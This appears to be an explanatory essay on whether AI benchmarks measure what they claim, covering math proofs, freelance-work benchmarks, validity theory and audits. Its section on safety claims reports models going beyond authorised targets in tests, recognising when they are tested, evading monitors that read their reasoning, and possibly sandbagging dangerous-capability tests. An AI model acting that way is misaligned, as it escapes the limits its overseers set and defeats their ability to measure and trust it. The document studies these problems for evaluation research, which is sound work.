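When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. A sceptic could use the checklist to question the benchmark score, asking how the builders chose the problems or whether any had leaked. Most of those doubts do not apply to the claim about open problems.

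In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the proof only in passing in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and leaves the details for a later post, but he says that it came from Anthropic's model Claude and was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model could not have memorised an earlier proof, because none existed. Nor could an answer format or a fooled grader have distorted the result, because the program accepts the argument only if each step follows. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is a small job for a short and famous statement. Most importantly, the proof is a direct example of AI helping to prove a major theorem, rather than a proxy for that ability.

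One proof is enough to show what AI can do, but not what it usually does. Researchers can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody counts the unannounced failures, and they can't infer from it how well the same model would advise a patient. To answer such questions, they need a benchmark, meaning a representative set of tasks and a count of the results. The proofs also don't vindicate the 2025 scores, which came from earlier models. But they show how risky it would have been to conclude from coverage of the review that AI's mathematical ability was an illusion.

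### Safety claims and models that recognise a test

Safety claims are harder to prove than claims about ability, which a single success can establish. Most safety claims are about what a model will not do, and no number of well-behaved answers can prove that it will always behave. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials on one test when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. How much a result of 0% shows depends on the number of trials. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, so 300 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 1%. Companies do not always publish the number. Reuel and Hardy complained to Fortune that OpenAI's technical report "doesn't even include the number of test items" for another GPT-6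 Astra test, an internal one on hallucination (making up facts).

The 3/n rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, but a model that recognises a test may not. In the review's terms this is a confounder, because the score then depends partly on whether the model recognises the test. The checklist has no item for this problem, and the closest items, on unrelated tasks and sensitivity to rewording, are about models that fail to show an ability they have. The omission is understandable because the review covered papers up to 2024, most of them about knowledge and skills. But a month before the review came out, Nolan (2025) had already reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

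Evaluation awareness has since become a standard topic in system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing it to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results together with the card's findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the overview, which Mowshowitz goes through point by point, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests.

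Mowshowitz takes the equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always detect when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, since more signs of awareness don't establish constant awareness, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But the signs probably undercount awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Similar scores from a more test-aware model are also weaker evidence of similar behaviour outside the test.

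This flaw also probably makes models look safer than they are. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, which would inflate its score. On a test of dangerous abilities, it might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises that worry about the new model's results on biological threats. A checklist item could ask builders to report how often models show signs of recognising the test, and to compare the scores with and without those signs. This would miss cases where a model recognises the test but shows no sign of it, so builders would also need test items that are hard to tell apart from real use. Fewer than one in ten of the reviewed benchmarks came close to having such items.

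## How benchmark builders and measurement researchers responded

Two people who build AI tests commented on the review in the November 2025 NBC News report. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, called the checklist a starting point. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, another research non-profit, said that systems often score high on a benchmark without meeting its goal. He had just published a benchmark meant to narrow that gap.

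### Benchmarks made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and Hendrycks's Remote Labor Index both came out shortly before the review, so neither was a reply to it. GDPval tests models on individual tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Labor Index* that models came close to human experts on GDPval's tasks, yet the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the Index's projects. Both tests concern economically valuable work, but someone who knew only one result would have badly misjudged the other.

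Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of their earlier work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and video animation. Each includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed scoring lists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

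Remote Labor Index followed several of the review's recommendations before the review was published. It kept 230 projects private, took its categories from an existing classification of freelance work, and sorted the failures by type. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, with some overlap. A corrupt file would be a confounder on an exam, because it hides what the model knows, but in paid work it is part of the phenomenon being measured, since a client can't use a file that doesn't open.

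The sample still leaves out work that involves a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and Mazeika and colleagues concede that an agent scoring 100% might do worse than people at such work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable, because almost all the work failed and chance alone could produce about that much agreement. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

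The best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also improved the set-up by giving agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts, so better models probably account for only part of the rise. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 21.3% for the next-best model. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so chance does not explain the 20-point lead.

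Human scoring is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI judge. The judge opened both products and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The testers adjusted its threshold until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3% on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human one (rank correlation 0.90). A judge like this can help compare models, but its pass rate cannot be used as an automation rate.

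One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

### Who has used the checklist

Researchers have taken up the review's vocabulary more visibly than its form. The clearest case of a new benchmark designed around its advice is *CRAwLeR*, a legal-retrieval benchmark from June 2026 by Maciej Jalocha and William Michelsen at the IT University of Copenhagen. They took their definition of construct validity from the review and used it to criticize earlier benchmarks, and they also applied the review's advice to their own.

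Search systems usually cut long documents into short passages, which can separate a rule from the text that explains it. In one example, a user asks whose costs the state reimburses if an officer is at fault for not completing training. The passage with the answer says only that the police get their costs back "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". The system needs paragraph 4(1) to identify this passage as relevant.

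Jalocha and Michelsen limited their benchmark to context identified by legal cross-references, which a program can detect, whereas earlier benchmarks claimed to measure the use of context in general. They removed questions that a system could already answer without context, then read a random sample of the rest and found that about 80% required it. In the best runs, the right passage was among the first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. They traced most of the failures to the language model that summarises the context, rather than to the search system.

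Jalocha and Michelsen's sampling is weaker. They used only seven documents per language and chose most of them to resemble one another to make the search harder. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on legal documents in general, though they tell readers to interpret the results narrowly.

CRAwLeR's appendices do not include the completed checklist that Bean and colleagues ask for. Published examples of completed checklists are hard to find, even though it is easy to find papers that cite the review. Some may be in appendices that a search by topic would miss, but there is little sign so far that researchers routinely complete the checklist.

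### The objection that validity needs a theory

Builders could also complete every item on the checklist and still not know what their benchmark measures. This objection follows from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's argument about what would fix the problems with current benchmarks, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). The paper cites the review as evidence of those problems but does not discuss the checklist.

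The argument starts from how people understand words such as "reasoning". Someone who hears that a person reasons well expects that person to do well at mathematics and complicated legal cases, and probably to have a good memory. People carry these expectations over to a language model when they read that it scored high on a reasoning benchmark. The score justifies these expectations only if the model's abilities are connected in roughly the same way as a person's.

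Cronbach and Meehl called a map of such connections a nomological network. The network describes how an ability relates to other abilities and to observable results, and on their account these relations give the ability its meaning. For reasoning, Freiesleben proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. The model has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, then broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top that explains why the abilities tend to be correlated.

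Researchers would draw up the network before writing any test items. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. A weighted average of the task scores would give a reasoning score. They would then test many models to see whether the scores relate as the network predicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores.

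Freiesleben considers two other accounts of validity and rejects both as a starting point. Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. This is hard to establish for language models because researchers studying their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Under Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, testers have to justify each conclusion they draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this leaves the ability poorly defined.

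The checklist resembles the inferential account in that its last recommendation is for builders to justify each step from definition to claim, and the same objection therefore applies. A team could define reasoning precisely, sample its items well, report error bars and describe every compromise without finding out whether the score is related to anything else, and good documentation would only reveal that this evidence was missing.

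Bean and colleagues could reply that they offer the checklist as an aid to design and reporting, and do not claim that completing it proves validity. The checklist also includes two parts of what Freiesleben wants: measuring the components of an ability separately and comparing a benchmark with others for similar phenomena. They mention factor analysis in the review too, but consider it less applicable to a single benchmark. That is reasonable, because one team with one dataset cannot map how all abilities relate.

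The reply works well for narrow benchmarks such as CRAwLeR, which can be interpreted without a theory of intelligence because Jalocha and Michelsen claim so little. It works less well for benchmarks of "reasoning", where a builder can satisfy the item on comparison by writing a paragraph, without providing any data.

Freiesleben's own proposal is difficult to apply because it relies on a theory developed for humans. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either a benchmark is faulty or the human theory does not fit language models. Freiesleben acknowledges that there is no simple way to decide, and recommends doubting the benchmarks first. But researchers who always did so would dismiss real differences between models and people as benchmark errors.

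The Remote Labor Index suggests that such differences exist. METR popularised the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can reliably complete by how long they take people. The measure is based on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across its freelance projects, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

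### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Testing how benchmarks relate to one another requires a large set of scores, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provided in September 2026. Meera Desai of the University of Michigan and ten colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Benchmark builders describe their aims in different words, so the team first sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal.

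Each benchmark ranks the models from best to worst. For every pair of benchmarks, Desai's team calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They adapted the usual checks for convergent and discriminant validity by comparing the average correlation for pairs that share a concept with the average for pairs that do not.

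They also looked at individual answers, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, the team hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, once using a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict clearly better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The method assumes that each benchmark measures only one ability, so the team treats a poor result as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a benchmark is invalid.

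Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a model that ranked high on one could rank much lower on another. Two such benchmarks could both be sound, since their builders may use a word like "bias" to mean different, equally sensible things, and the team's labels were themselves broad. But a good score on one safety benchmark gives little reason to expect good scores on others with the same label.

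The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for different abilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability, so a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may carry much the same information. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Builders who follow the checklist test the effect of format within their own benchmark, but they need results from other benchmarks to detect this overlap.

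The team separately tested BBQ, a social-bias benchmark that an earlier factor analysis had tied to reasoning. They took the average strength of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the average strength of its correlations with other bias benchmarks. The result was positive, which means that BBQ's accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning score. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, and accuracy counts the correct answers, so it makes sense that careful reading helps. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, but a better score may mean that the model reasons better, with no change in its bias.

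These comparisons can show that tests disagree, but not which one is right. Researchers have to know what each builder meant by the concept to judge that, so the review's first recommendation, to define the phenomenon, also matters here. Freiesleben's network would add predictions about how closely the tests should agree.

### Separating ability from size

Differences in model size, rather than benchmark design, may largely explain why capability benchmarks agree so closely. The models in Desai's study whose sizes are public ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so rankings on two unrelated tests can look alike because both mostly put large models above small ones.

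Ryan Othniel Kearns, the review's second author, had worked on this problem before the review came out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that reached a wider audience in February 2026, proposed a "structured capabilities model". This model estimates a few underlying abilities from the benchmark scores and sizes of many language models.

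Kearns combined psychologists' factor models with computer scientists' scaling laws. Factor models allow for measurement error but leave out model size, so the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or from a summary of other scores, but they don't account for measurement error, and the abilities they produce are hard to interpret and fit the original benchmarks too closely. In the combined model, size helps predict ability, and ability helps predict each score, with some room for error.

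Kearns tested the model on scores from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard for the varied tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. It did better than a factor model on measures of fit that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a scaling-law model did. The second test is more persuasive because an estimate of ability should help predict performance on tasks the researcher has not yet used.

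The thesis supplies some of the statistical work that a checklist can't, but it doesn't establish what the estimated abilities are. A researcher still has to look at which tasks go together and name the result. The method is also harder to apply to the leading models, which people most want answers about, because companies seldom publish their size.

### Audits and official guidance

A validity check can itself be faulty. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common type of check in which an auditor edits test items and sees whether the score changes. Rewording a question should not change the score, but changing its substance usually should. They audited five safety benchmarks with two small models and recorded the mistakes in their own work.

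Several problems with the evaluation would not have been visible in the final figures. One set of formatting edits to BBQ and to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, never reached the program that scored the models, so the scores did not change. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for robustness. In another case, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of responses and counted the rest as wrong. The team also introduced a new error while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only by inspecting the raw output.

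Li and colleagues studied only one audit, so their work cannot show how common such errors are, but it does matter for regulation. They point out that the EU's AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards body NIST and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular academic benchmark. An official would need the raw outputs, or at least a record of checks on them, to trust a validity audit submitted as part of that evidence.

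NIST has since written two drafts on evaluation, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3, and the international network of AI institutes issued a best-practice document in July 2026. Much of the review's advice had already appeared by 2024 in Miller's paper on error bars and the BetterBench criteria, so overlap with the NIST and network documents would not show that the review influenced them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has also begun auditing benchmarks. Its page on the freelance benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, carries the label "Not enough info". The institute also compares benchmark results with how models perform on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.
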